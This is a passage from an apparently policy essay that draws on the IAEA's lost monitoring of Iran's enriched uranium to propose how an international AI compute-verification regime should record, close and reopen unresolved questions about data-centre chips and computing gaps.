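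The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the nuclear deal's "snapback" mechanism, which restores the old UN sanctions unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted. This means no permanent member can protect Iran with a veto. The sanctions returned in late September. Iran, China and Russia say the three countries had no right to trigger the snapback because they had broken the deal themselves.

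In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on how inspections could resume, but Iran ended that agreement in November after another critical resolution. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped nearly all its remaining work in the country. In June Iran told the agency that there was no reason to keep examining the old questions.

Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA should normally verify such material every month, but it has not been able to since June 2025, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). Iran says that monitoring cannot resume while the US president threatens further attacks, though it promises to meet its obligations when conditions allow. *West presses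 Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the Board's November meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

Inspectors have no new measurement of Iran's enriched uranium to compare with the old one, so this is not a discrepancy in the usual sense. Iran's foreign minister said in March that the uranium was under rubble, which may be true, but nobody has checked. The IAEA calls this a loss of "continuity of knowledge", meaning that it can no longer connect what it once verified with what exists now.

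If inspectors lost access to the hypothetical data centre for 18 months, they could scan its 100,000 chips on their return and compare the serial numbers with the old register. They would find it much harder to establish what the chips had done in the meantime. At full use, the chips could have provided about 1.3 billion GPU-hours, enough for more than 4,600 banned training runs.

### What to record when closing a compute question

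Parties to an AI agreement might also want to close a question for political reasons. Suppose the meters at one party's data centre show 4% more computing than its logs every month for a year, and the party cannot explain the gap. It then offers to accept permanent inspectors at all its sites if the others drop the matter. The other governments might sensibly agree, because the inspectors would be worth more than another year of argument.

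The political body should state in its decision that it is closing the question and that the inspectorate has not resolved it. It should attach the inspectorate's assessment unchanged, with a list of the answers the inspectorate did not accept. Otherwise the party could present the closure as proof of its innocence, as Iran's foreign minister did.

Inspectors should also keep their raw readings and method of analysis, because they would need them to reanalyse a data centre's gap later. With a systematic error of 2%, the year's 4% gap would be 1.9 standard errors from zero, below the alarm threshold. If test jobs on the same hardware later reduced that error to 0.5% and the gap remained at 4%, it would be 4.6 standard errors from zero and would need an explanation, even though the party had done nothing new. The laboratory gap in Iran seems to have changed in much the same way.

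The register's new baseline also needs to be accurate. If 600 chips were missing when the parties closed the question, it should list them as unverified so that inspectors keep looking for them at other sites.

The parties should also record what they received in return for closing the question. The extra access Iran gave inspectors lasted about five years. An AI agreement could borrow from the snapback mechanism and reopen the inquiry automatically if the inspectorate certified that the promised access had ended, unless the political body voted to keep it closed. Neither the United States nor China could then block the reopening alone, even under the MIRI draft.

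The party would need protection too, or it would have little reason to accept the bargain. As long as it kept its promises, other governments should not be able to reopen the question on the same evidence just because relations had worsened. New evidence, including a better analysis of old readings, should be enough to reopen it, and the party could not refuse to answer because the matter was closed. If one of the 600 chips turned up running in an unregistered building, inspectors should be able to reopen the case that day without waiting for a vote.
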